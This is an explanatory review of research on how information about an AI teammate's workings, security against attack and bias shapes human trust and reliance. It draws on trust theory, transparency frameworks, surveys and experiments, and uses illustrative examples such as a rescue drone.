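# How transparency about an AI's workings, security and bias shapes human trust in AI teammates

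## What do trust, transparency and "AI teammate" mean?

Research on trust in AI teammates examines how people who share their work with an AI system decide how far to depend on it. Psychologists, computer scientists and human factors engineers, who fit machines to the people operating them, all study this question. In 1975, well before today's AI, the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed that trust might shape people's dealings with automation much as it shapes their dealings with each other. Researchers tested the idea in laboratories and factories over the following decades. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews those studies, and later authors still use its definitions.

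*Adding AI to the org chart*, an article from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that 31% of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance already think of AI as a teammate or employee. About 23% said that their company lists AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) on its organisation chart.

People working with an AI teammate often know less about it than they would about a human colleague. According to the literature, they need to understand how the system reaches its conclusions, how well its makers have protected it against attack, and what biases it has. Many experiments test whether such knowledge raises trust, but more trust isn't necessarily well-placed trust, since people can come to trust an AI more without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

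### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else, which they call an agent, will help them reach their goals when they are vulnerable and can't be sure of the outcome. The agent can be a person or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because trust matters only when something is at stake. Someone who checks every sum by hand, for example, doesn't need to trust their calculator.

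Earlier writers had disagreed over whether trust was an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of taking one. Lee and See dealt with this by borrowing a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. In this scheme trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI's advice or leaving a task to it. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone who doubts a system may use it anyway because their employer insists.

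Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, regardless of how much people trust it. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". When an AI advises a person, the corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance (accepting the AI's output when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right).

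The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, one of Lee and See's cases, shows how people's trust and reliance can stay the same when a system's trustworthiness changes. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The system became untrustworthy when the fault occurred, but the crew went on trusting and relying on it as before, so their trust became overtrust.

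Suppose the navigation system had kept working. If the owners had ordered the officers to plot the ship's position by hand, reliance would have fallen, but the officers would have thought as well of the system as ever. If a rumour of faults on another ship had reached the bridge, trust would have fallen, even though the equipment was sound and company rules still required the crew to use it. Calibration can also improve while average trust and hours of use stay the same. For example, officers might learn to trust the system more in open water and less near the coast, so that their trust fits the system better. Lee and See call this specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the system as a whole.

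Too little trust is also a problem. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### When an AI counts as a teammate

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report concerned mainly with military operations, defines a team as an interdependent group whose members each have their own role and responsibilities and pursue a shared goal. According to the report, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on such a role, works interdependently with the other members and has some autonomy in that role. A soldier may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these remain tools because they have no role of their own and no understanding of the task. By the same test, several people who separately send information to an officer and receive orders from them are not a team either.

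An AI does not have to resemble a human to meet the test. The National Academies committee points out that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that a search dog or a drone need not search the way a person would. Being on the team also does not give the AI equal authority, and the committee accepts the general view in the field that a human should be in charge.

Some laboratory set-ups clearly meet this standard. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) describes an experiment on reconnaissance flights in which an AI navigates, one person flies the aircraft and another photographs the targets. No member can do another's job, and the mission fails if any of them performs badly.

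Researchers disagree about whether to call AI a "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers cannot build the perfect teammate the word suggests and that it will mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the system serves human goals and that humans stay in control. In 2022, the National Academies committee conceded that current systems fell well short of good teammates, but it wanted to keep the word because it draws designers' attention to what a good teammate would have to do.

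A different complaint is that researchers call AI systems teammates too freely. Hughes and Habli sorted 54 experimental studies of "human-AI teams", from 53 papers, by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, with 18 studies, an AI makes a recommendation and one person accepts or rejects it. That person could have done the whole task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the AI is more than a tool. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies (46%) drop out if a teammate must have unique capabilities and people must perceive it as a teammate. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, had already judged that many of the AI "team members" in experiments are better seen as tools. What studies find about trust when people check an AI's image labels one by one may therefore not carry over to a crew that shares leadership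 with an AI during a mission.

The label can also change how people behave. Emma Wiles of Boston University and her co-authors gave managers identical drafts and described the source as either an AI employee or an AI tool. Among managers whose organisations already had AI on the organisation chart, the "employee" label led them to catch 16% fewer errors, make 44% more requests for further review and place more of the responsibility on the AI. It had little effect on the other managers. A result in only one subgroup is weaker evidence than a difference across the whole sample, though the word "employee" may plausibly matter more to managers whose company lists AI on its organisation chart.

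In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Terry and colleagues (2026) observed a persistent AI agent shared by several teams at a large technology company. The agent acted without waiting for requests. Its arrival upset unspoken rules about how colleagues work together, and the teams had to renegotiate whom to trust and who makes decisions.

RC Trust's *Tool or Team-Mate?* summarises a 2026 paper in which ten researchers propose separating three questions that the "tool or teammate" debate mixes: what a system does, what role it should have, and how people experience it. Defining an AI teammate as a system that has its own role and works interdependently with people towards a shared goal answers only the first question. It leaves open whether the system's colleagues feel that it is one of them and who is responsible for its mistakes.

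### Transparency and its objects

Writers use "transparency" for many things, including an organisation's openness and public access to data. The National Academies committee limits it to what a person needs to oversee or work with an AI system, and adopts an older definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". It then divides transparency into two parts.

Display transparency is real-time information on what a system is doing, what it intends and what it expects. Explanation is information on the reasons for a system's decision or answer, usually given afterwards. An AI navigator provides display transparency when its screen shows the current heading, the next waypoint and the expected time of arrival. It provides an explanation when it adds that it avoided a valley because of forecast wind. An explanation that follows the AI's decision may still come before the human's,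 as when a doctor reads the reasons for a recommended drug before prescribing anything.

The committee expects live displays and explanations to help at different times. In fast operations people have little capacity to read explanations, so they base their decisions mainly on the live display, while explanations improve their understanding of the system for next time. When there is time to think, both can affect the current decision. The committee also notes a contrary view that people in demanding military settings are too overloaded to evaluate an AI as it works, and must therefore learn about it beforehand in training or afterwards in a debriefing.

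MYCIN, an early medical expert system, justified its conclusions by listing the chain of rules that led to them. Current systems can seldom be explained so directly, because they learn their behaviour from data and even their makers cannot easily tell why they produced a given output. A large language model can, however, write out intermediate text before its answer, known as a reasoning trace. This text can read as a fluent and persuasive explanation, but it is faithful only if it matches what actually produced the output.

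Hughes and Habli describe a simulated rescue in which an AI teammate flies a drone over an area to find hostages and marks their locations on a map, while a human teammate can take over the controls. Transparency about the AI's workings would show the human which sectors the drone has covered and why the AI marked a particular building.

Transparency about security would cover how vulnerable the drone is to attack. An enemy might transmit false position data, so that every mark on the map lands two streets away. The drone would then be a compromised AI, meaning a system that an attacker has altered, hijacked or fed false data. Its teammate would want to know whether the drone can detect a false signal and whether it has detected one today.

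AI bias is systematic error that often disadvantages some groups. It can come from a system's data, its design or the way people use it. For example, if the developers trained the drone to recognise people using mostly pictures of adults, it might regularly overlook children. The National Academies committee cites work suggesting that showing human teammates the raw data behind an assessment helps them see a system's limits or biases.

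A good explanation of the drone's reasoning might reveal neither the attack nor the bias. If the attack had given the drone a false position, its reasons for marking a building would still look sound, and no explanation would cover a child it never detected. Lee and See base trust on what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it, and their account also doesn't treat security or bias separately.

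### How researchers measure trust

Researchers can measure trust as an attitude with a questionnaire. A common one is the Trust in Automation Scale, on which people rate 12 items, such as how dependable a system is and how wary of it they feel. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such questionnaires, describes a 2025 study in which McGrath and colleagues validated the scale for current AI and produced a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. The review cautions that a high or low score cannot establish that a person has good judgment.

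Trust surveys written for human relationships or for automation may also miss what is particular to human-AI teams, according to *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025). The National Academies committee says distrust may be a separate attitude, not just the low end of trust. After highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to form two clusters, which an average would hide.

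Other researchers watch what people do, and many treat reliance as trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice. Experimenters reported the accuracy of the final decision in 16 of them, and in eight they reported agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's. Raees and Papangelis object that neither number shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Agreement counts accepting a wrong answer the same as accepting a right one, and accuracy can rise merely because people defer more often to an AI that is usually right.

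An invented example illustrates the objection. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts or rejects each answer, first without explanations and then with them, on a comparable set of questions. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. The last column shows the results for someone who accepts every answer without looking.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Accepting everything |
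|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 18 (90%) | 20 (100%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 70 | 94 | 100 |
| Good decisions | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25 points | 5 points | 0 points |

With explanations, the person becomes less selective about which of the AI's answers to accept, even though both of the usual measures improve. Agreement rises from 70 to 94 and good decisions rise from 70 to 78. But without explanations the person was 25 percentage points more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, and with them the difference is only 5 points. The person now accepts nine in ten of the AI's errors, up from half. This is close to accepting every answer, which would have produced 80 good decisions without any thought.

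The gain therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Explanations raise the acceptance of right answers by 20 percentage points and of wrong answers by 40. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, explanations change the number of good decisions per 100 by 20*p* − 40(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is two-thirds. If the AI were right only half the time and people behaved the same way, explanations would cut good decisions from 62.5 to 52.5 per 100. Even at 80% accuracy, people accept 16 more right answers per 100 cases but also 8 more wrong ones, so explanations do net harm if accepting an error is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a correct answer.

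The gap between acceptance rates does not separate judging the AI well from already knowing the answer. Of the 60 right answers that the person accepted without explanations, they might have given 55 unaided. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Researchers can then count how often people switch when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they hold firm when they start out right and the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues introduced these two measures in 2023 as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, and about half of the reviewed experiments use them. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, and seven experiments used a simulated AI, so the results from even these better measures come mostly from people with little experience of the task and little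 to lose by getting it wrong.

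## What do people say they need to know before trusting an AI teammate?

Experimenters testing whether information about an AI teammate changes people's trust must first choose which information to show. Some researchers have listed what a system should make visible, and others have asked people what would make them trust one. Both kinds of work deal mostly with how a system reaches its conclusions, and far less with attacks and bias.

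### What experts think a system should show

The National Academies committee compiled its list from the key points of earlier research and sorted them by type of information and by level of "situation awareness". Situation awareness is how well someone understands what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The table condenses the list and adds invented examples about a drone that searches buildings for hostages.

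| What the system should show | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state and mode | The drone is searching the north side on autopilot. |
| Goals, plans and progress | It has searched 7 of 12 buildings and will go to the school next. |
| Reasons | It marked a house because its heat camera picked up three people. |
| Limits and likely errors | It cannot see through metal roofs. |
| Confidence | It puts the chance that the shapes are people at 70%. |
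| What it expects to happen | It will finish in nine minutes unless the wind rises. |
| History and reliability | On past missions, nine in ten of its marks were right. |
| Team roles | The drone searches, and the operator decides where to send rescuers. |

Earlier authors agree most on the need for information about a system's state, goals, plans and progress, while only some of them also ask for its history. The committee expects information about the team to matter more as systems become teammates, because members' tasks can change during a mission.

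Confidence covers several things. The committee adopts a model by the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and Debra Jones, which separates uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether a chosen action will work. For example, the drone's camera might be failing, or it might work well but show a shape that could be a person or a rolled-up carpet. If it is a person, they might leave before the rescuers arrive, and even if they stay, the rescuers might choose the wrong door. An operator given only a single figure of 70% would not know which of these to worry about.

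The closest item to security on the committee's list is data uncertainty, which includes the credibility of sensors and sources. Information about it would help with a weak or contradictory signal, but not with false positions that an attacker has made look credible. Bias is one of the committee's nine areas for research on human-AI teams, but the committee mentions it only in passing when discussing what a system should show.

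The list also does not rank its items. The committee found that studies of transparency varied widely in the information they provided, and it called for research on which kinds are most valuable in real time. Too much information sometimes had a negative effect, depending on the operator's personality, so showing everything is not a safe default.

One of the works behind the committee's list is by Joseph Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, objected that researchers had mostly reduced transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He proposed six categories, which he called models. Four cover what a robot should tell people about itself and its surroundings:

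- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it generally treats people, including whether and when it might override a human order.
- The task model covers what the robot is doing, its goals and progress, what it can do in the present conditions, and its errors.
- The analytical model covers the principles by which it makes decisions.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time limits.

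The other two models cover what the robot knows about its human colleagues. The teamwork model sets out who is responsible for what and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers signs of overload, distress or fatigue, so that the robot can offer to take over some work.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. A supervisor who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who knows it should be returning to base will suspect a fault. If the robot warns that its sensors detect life signs less reliably in mountains, the supervisor can send a human search party instead.

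His example of the analytical model comes close to addressing security. A robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with readings from ground sensors, and its human teammate learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors. Because the teammate knows how the robot combines its data, they can see that its conclusions are now suspect and steer it by hand. But the warning about the attack comes from elsewhere, and none of the six categories requires the robot to provide it.

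Lyons did not expect a screen to convey all of this. He thought training could teach people a robot's purpose and how it analyses data, and he warned against relying on studies in which novices use a robot briefly without that background.

Military engineers pay more attention to attacks, but usually as a problem for designers to solve. In *Trusted Partners*, Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) describe an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after someone altered pixels in a way people couldn't see. They found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly. Most try to build trust into the system through transparency, explainability, auditability, reliability, robustness and responsiveness. Robustness may make a drone harder to fool, but the operator won't know what the drone can withstand unless someone tells them. Konaev and her colleagues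 consider this engineering necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust.

### First trust and lasting trust

People may need different information at different times. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Robotics* (Siau and Wang, 2018) distinguishes initial trust, which people can form before they have any experience of a system, from continuous trust, which develops as they use it.

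In one account, five factors shape initial trust: how the system looks, the public image of AI, reviews from other users, transparency and explainability, and the chance to try the system. Seven factors shape continuous trust: usability and reliability, collaboration and communication, sociability and bonding, security and privacy protection, interpretability, fear of losing one's job, and whether the AI's goals match human goals. Of this report's three subjects, understanding how the system works appears in both lists, security appears only in the second, and bias appears in neither.

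Siau and Wang use "security" to mean that the system is safe to operate and protects data, which matters because machine learning uses so much of it. This is different from whether an attacker has changed what the system does. A company could protect its customers' records perfectly while its AI acted on false sensor readings. Conversely, someone whose records leaked might have good reason to distrust the company even though the AI's advice was still sound.

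Their article is a conceptual one for managers and reports no experiment to show that the factors operate at the stages they propose. Many of the factors give people no information about the system. One of their examples, a robot's resemblance to a dog, may win initial trust without showing how well the robot performs. The two authors want to increase trust, so their list mixes factors that would help a person judge a system with factors that would simply make the person like it.

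### What people answer when asked

Surveys that ask people directly help check what the experts chose to include. For *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) invited 13 staff at their own company, Sonalysts, who had military backgrounds and command and control experience, to take a survey, and 12 completed it. In one open question, they asked what characteristics of an autonomous teammate would lead respondents to trust or distrust it. Two researchers separately sorted the answers into themes and then agreed on a common list.

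The most common theme was understanding the agent's decision logic, which only three people mentioned. Two mentioned transparency about data, two a history of good performance, and two an agent's ability to signal when it can't handle a problem. One person each asked for explanations, knowledge of how developers had trained the agent, and a way to see the raw sensor data. Two people said that erratic or plainly wrong actions would damage their trust, and one each cited surprise, faulty information, actions taken without a human, and biases.

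Security against attack is not among the themes, even though the respondents had military experience. One person came closest when answering a different question, wanting an agent that would not be misled by faulty or unreliable data. With so few respondents, the absence of security from the themes is weak evidence that the concern is rare. If one in ten such experts would raise security unprompted, a random sample of 12 would include none of them 28% of the time. Likewise, one mention of bias cannot show whether that concern is rare or common.

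The same survey asked respondents to rate 11 features that the researchers had picked from the literature. They agreed most strongly that an autonomous teammate must notify others of its progress and changes in its state, and next that it must accept guidance as priorities change. When the question was open-ended, only one person had asked for good communication skills. This suggests that people may care about things they don't think of unprompted, though the comparison is loose because the ratings concerned what a research simulator should include, not the respondents' own trust.

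Most of the group had little or no experience with autonomous agents. Five said they used no autonomous systems, and others named products such as car navigation. The group was therefore largely imagining a teammate they had never worked with.

Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, collected far more answers, though about products instead of teammates. More than 450 people in over 30 countries read short descriptions of eight pairs of invented systems, such as an app that recommends restaurants and another that recommends investments. For each pair, they chose which system they would be more likely to trust and which they expected to give better output. They could explain both choices, and Inie analysed 3,099 explanations.

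Many respondents simply preferred the system that was more useful or relevant to them. In the answers that said more about trustworthiness, Inie identified four lines of reasoning:

- Some people trust a system more if a human is in control, because they doubt that a machine can perform as well.
- Others do not want to trust what they cannot question or explain, and prefer systems whose users have the expertise to check the output.
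- Some are wary of anything that uses AI, because of risks to privacy, the harm a failure would do, or possible bias.
- Others think many problems too messy for an algorithm, and trust AI mainly with tasks that look simple or numerical.

How a system works matters most in the second line of reasoning, but these people also accept remedies other than explanations. One respondent preferred an AI that assists lawyers to one that assists jurors, because lawyers could check its answers and jurors would not know how to question them. The respondent did not ask to understand either system. In a team, knowing that a competent colleague reviews the AI's work might serve the same purpose.

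Inie named the third line of reasoning OPSEC, after the military term "operations security", but the answers mostly concern surveillance, data leaks and who controls personal information. People raised these worries about systems that did not exist. Such concerns can evidently decide whether someone trusts a product in the first place, although Siau and Wang place security and privacy under continuous trust.

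The words "fair" and "ethic" (including longer forms such as "ethical") each appeared only three times in the more than 3,000 answers. Inie suggests that either fairness matters little to people's judgments of trust, or it matters but they use other words for it. We can't tell which from a word count. Some respondents did worry about bias, including one who would not learn from a machine because "learning has the potential for bias".

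### How often workings, security and bias appear

*Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead* (Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues, 2023), a summary of research for a New Zealand science programme, comes closest to treating transparency, security and fairness equally. It lists all three among the factors that affect trust in digital technology.

The evidence for each entry differs. For transparency and explanation, Blincoe and her colleagues cite several studies, including research showing that software users want explanations of complex decisions. For security, they cite a framework for judging software and Siau and Wang's list. For fairness, they show that AI systems can learn and amplify historical bias, but not that people who learn of the bias trust the system less. They also cite an earlier literature review by Lockey and colleagues, whose five main challenges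 for trust in AI include explainability and privacy but not bias or protection against attack.

| Source | Workings | Security | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Most of the list | Only the credibility of sensors and data | One passing mention |
| Lyons | Task and analytical models | An example about compromised sensors | No category |
| Siau and Wang | Both stages of trust | Continuous trust, as safe operation and data protection | Not a factor |
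| McCarthy and colleagues | Most common theme (3 of 12 people for decision logic) | Not a theme | 1 of 12 people |
| Inie | One of four lines of reasoning | Mostly privacy and data leaks | One of several risks; "fair" appears three times |
| Blincoe and colleagues | Listed | Listed with privacy | Listed as fairness |

Some of these six sources draw on others. The National Academies committee drew on Lyons, and Blincoe and her colleagues drew on Siau and Wang, so a gap in an earlier list can carry over into a later one. Authors also use different terms for the same thing. Schuetz, Kuai and colleagues (2025), in *A qualitative systematic review of trust in technology*, say that inconsistent names and measures make findings in this field hard to compare and combine.

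Reviewers' choices also affect how prominent each topic appears. *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance* (2025) covers 37 papers and includes ethics alongside transparency and explanation as a source of trust. It treats bias as a threat to an AI teammate's integrity and briefly mentions malicious AI. But ethics was one of the topics used to narrow the selection, so its prominence in the review cannot show how common it is in research on AI teammates generally.

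Even with these cautions, a system's workings get much deeper treatment than security or bias. On workings, the National Academies committee could cite a review of 15 studies of transparency in automation, and experiments that added plans, reasons and uncertainty to a display step by step. The lists mostly name security and bias without elaborating, and by security they often mean privacy. None of them offers much guidance to a teammate who wants to know whether an enemy has hijacked a drone.

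### Whether stated needs predict trust

People can give honest reasons for trusting a system and still be mistaken about the system, or about what would change their minds. In Inie's survey, some respondents stated sensible needs but misunderstood the systems, so their choices did not meet those needs. Some descriptions used the term "neural networks" and others used "weighted networks" instead. One respondent judged a system more accurate because it did not use neural networks, although only the wording had changed. Several people preferred a driverless bus to a driverless truck because they assumed the bus would have a driver.

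People may also fail to mention something that would affect them strongly. Inie cites an experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues with an AI that estimates calories, where "fairness about bias" had the strongest influence on trust scores. But hardly anyone in Inie's own survey used the word "fair". The two studies involved different people and systems, so they don't directly contradict each other. One plausible explanation is that an experiment can show participants information about bias, while an open question relies on them to think of it. A survey may therefore underestimate how much people would react to news of bias or of an attack.

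People ask for explanations, but the National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations raised trust, at the risk of over-reliance, even when they contained no meaningful new information. Someone who says "I need to understand how it decides" might be satisfied by an explanation that doesn't tell them how it decides.

Some influences on trust are not information a system could display. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in 12 countries. Positive experiences with AI and a feeling of connectedness when using it were associated with greater trust in every country, while the role of people's confidence in their ability to use AI varied by country. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who already trust AI may enjoy it more. However, only one of McCarthy's 12 respondents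 named familiarity with an agent as a reason to trust it.

The needs people state help predict what they will look for and which questions they will ask, but are a poor guide to what they should know. The operator of a hijacked drone needs to hear about the attack even if they wouldn't have mentioned security in a survey, and the warning should lower their trust.

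## Why should knowing more about an AI change how far people trust it?

News that a drone has been hijacked should plainly lower its operator's trust in it. It is less clear how that trust should change when the operator reads a page on how the drone recognises people, or learns that it finds adults more reliably than children. Most theories of trust explain the effect of such information through the beliefs it changes, but on some accounts people respond mainly to the fact that someone offered it, whatever it contains.

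### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Much of the research starts from a theory about human colleagues. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that they will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This definition makes trust an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude, but both separate trust from the act of relying on someone.

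People form this willingness by judging three qualities. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an employee with technical analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good for the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust. A junior employee may hide mistakes from an honest, highly skilled mentor who has no particular attachment to them, since the mentor might use the information for the company's good at the employee's expense. People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

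Information changes trust by changing these judgments. People then compare their trust with the risk they see in the situation, and rely on the other party if their trust is greater than that risk. Information can therefore change reliance by changing the perceived risk, while trust stays the same. An operator who hears that rescuers will look through a window before breaking down a door has less to lose by following the drone's map, even though the drone is no better.

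Mayer and colleagues argue that predictability is not the same as trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees respond by keeping bad news to themselves. The National Academies committee defines transparency as understandability and predictability. If Mayer and colleagues are right, people who can foresee what an AI teammate will do will trust it more only when they like what they foresee. An explanation of its workings should therefore raise trust when it shows skill or sound principles, and lower it when it shows neither.

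Security affects a different quality: whose interests the AI serves. A hijacked drone may fly and recognise people as well as ever while serving the attacker, so someone who judged it on skill alone would go on trusting it. If its makers had known about the weakness and kept quiet, people who learned of this would also trust the makers' integrity less.

Bias bears mostly on integrity, which for Mayer and his colleagues includes fairness. It is less clear how people should react to a bias in their favour. The closest case in the theory is a manager who gives one employee resources at other people's expense. That employee has seen only kindness from the manager, but may wonder how long it will last. According to Mayer and his colleagues, the employee's trust in the manager depends partly on how ready the employee is to trust in general.

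The theory covers only trust in parties who seem to act of their own will. A farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain, but in this theory that is not trust. Some people may see an AI teammate as more like the weather than a colleague, and look for benevolence in its developer instead.

### What a system does, how it works and why it exists

According to Lee and See, people can base trust in an automated system on its performance (what it does and has done), its process (how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) or its purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in trust between people. Automation embodies its designers' intentions, though it has none of its own.

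People use what they know about one basis for trust to fill in the others. An operator may infer from good results that an AI's method is sound, or use an understanding of the method to predict its results. Trust is sturdier when it has several bases. Someone who has only seen a drone succeed has little reason to keep trusting it when it fails, while someone who knows how it works can judge whether the failure is likely to recur.

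Lee and See report experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large but constant error, and in which people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. So telling people about a weakness need not destroy their trust. An operator who knows that a drone cannot see through metal roofs can keep using it everywhere else.

Researchers have disagreed about what people base their trust on first. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe older definitions in which trust begins when an operator forms an accurate mental model of the system, and only then depends on whether the system does its job correctly. But in one experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with faith in it, and only later based their trust on its dependability and predictability. Lee and See conclude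 that there is no fixed order and that trust develops from whatever information is available. A statement of purpose may therefore influence people most when an AI teammate is new and they have no record of its performance to compare the statement with.

Each basis for trust can mislead people about a compromised AI. Its good record dates from before the attack, its method may be sound but fed false data, and it no longer serves the purpose its designers intended. Lee and See cite a study in which failures due to sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, and they suggest that some systems should help operators tell the two apart. The distinction matters because an attacker, unlike a worn part, can time a failure to do the most harm.

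A single performance figure can hide bias. Suppose the drone finds 95% of adults but only 60% of children, and nine in ten of the people it looks for are adults. Its overall success rate is 91.5%, and an operator who knows only that figure will trust the drone far too much at a school. Information about bias should therefore make trust more specific, in Lee and See's sense, and not simply lower it.

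Having the right information isn't enough, because people process it in three ways. Analytic processing means reasoning about evidence and likely outcomes. Analogical processing means judging by category, rules or reputation, as when people trust an engineer because of the training engineers receive. Affective processing means responding with feeling when a system meets or violates expectations. Lee and See think feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

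People can respond to features that have little to do with how well a system works. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on details such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in one study gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better than a more capable one that nobody can understand.

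### Trust before and during use

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 127 experiments on trust in automation and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It varies with age, gender, culture and personality, according to *Trust in automated vehicles*. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the weather, the task or the person's confidence in their own ability. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes its two parts, initial learned trust before use and dynamic learned trust during use. These are much like Siau and Wang's initial and continuous trust.

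Transparency acts mainly on learned trust, so the other layers of trust limit what it can do. Lee and See cite a study in which drivers lost more trust in a car navigation aid after it made errors if they were in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way, than if they were in an unfamiliar one. An honest account of an AI's mistakes could therefore affect an expert and a beginner differently. A trusting disposition does not necessarily make people careless, though. In another experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of an automated system's failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

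The layers also suggest when each kind of information should matter. A manual on the drone's workings, or a certificate that it resists false position signals, changes initial learned trust, while a warning during a flight changes dynamic learned trust. Bias is hard to notice through use, because one operator may never handle enough cases involving children to see that the drone misses them. With long experience, the operator may trust a biased system more and more unless someone who has compared many cases tells them about the bias.

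Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, measured how trust changes with use. Participants judged whether a simulated question-answering system had answered each of 60 questions correctly. For each question, they saw the system's confidence score, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the system was right. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't already know the answers. For one group, the confidence scores were a useful guide to the system's accuracy throughout. Another group saw the same kind of system, except that it gave wrong answers with high confidence on questions 11 to 15.

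The group that saw the five errors bet an average of 5 cents and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the control group. After the errors, it earned about 4.0 cents a question, compared with 5.2 in the control group, even though the system was now behaving equally well for both. In another experiment, a single confident error did not reduce bets by a statistically significant amount, but three did.

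These bets measure how sure people were of their own judgment of the system, so smaller bets don't necessarily mean that people rejected more answers. Still, the experiment shows that misleading information about an AI can make later information less useful. After the AI's confidence scores had misled people a few times, they made worse use of even accurate scores.

Trust can also stay low after a system improves. Lee and See point out that people who distrust a controller take over by hand and then see little of how it performs, so they may miss the improvement. Display transparency could help by letting people watch what the AI would have done. The situation-awareness model of transparency classifies the information such a display should show.

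### Transparency as a cue

The account so far depends on people learning from information about an AI, and research on persuasion gives a reason to doubt that they always do. In the 1980s, psychologists including Shelly Chaiken, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguished two ways of responding to a message. People who are motivated and able to think about it weigh its arguments, which Chaiken called systematic processing. Others rely on shortcuts, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long argument is a strong one", which she called heuristic processing.

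Vera Liao and S. Shyam Sundar applied this distinction to AI in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022). In their model, people cannot observe an AI's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues in what the AI produces, what its makers disclose about it, and how people interact with it. Someone may study an explanation and conclude that the AI has reasoned well, or may notice only that there is an explanation and conclude that a system that gives reasons must be reliable.

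This kind of cue would account for the studies, cited by the National Academies committee, in which explanations raised trust without adding meaningful new information. It should most affect people who are busy or bored, or who lack the relevant knowledge. An operator in the middle of a rescue wants to get the decision right but has little time to read.

The same mechanism applies to security and bias. A padlock symbol or a "tested for fairness" label could raise trust among people who have no idea what anyone tested. Bad news could also work as a cue, so a notice of a small, well-measured bias might lower trust as much as a notice of a large one. Even a reassuring page about protection against hijacking might lower trust by making people think about hijacking.

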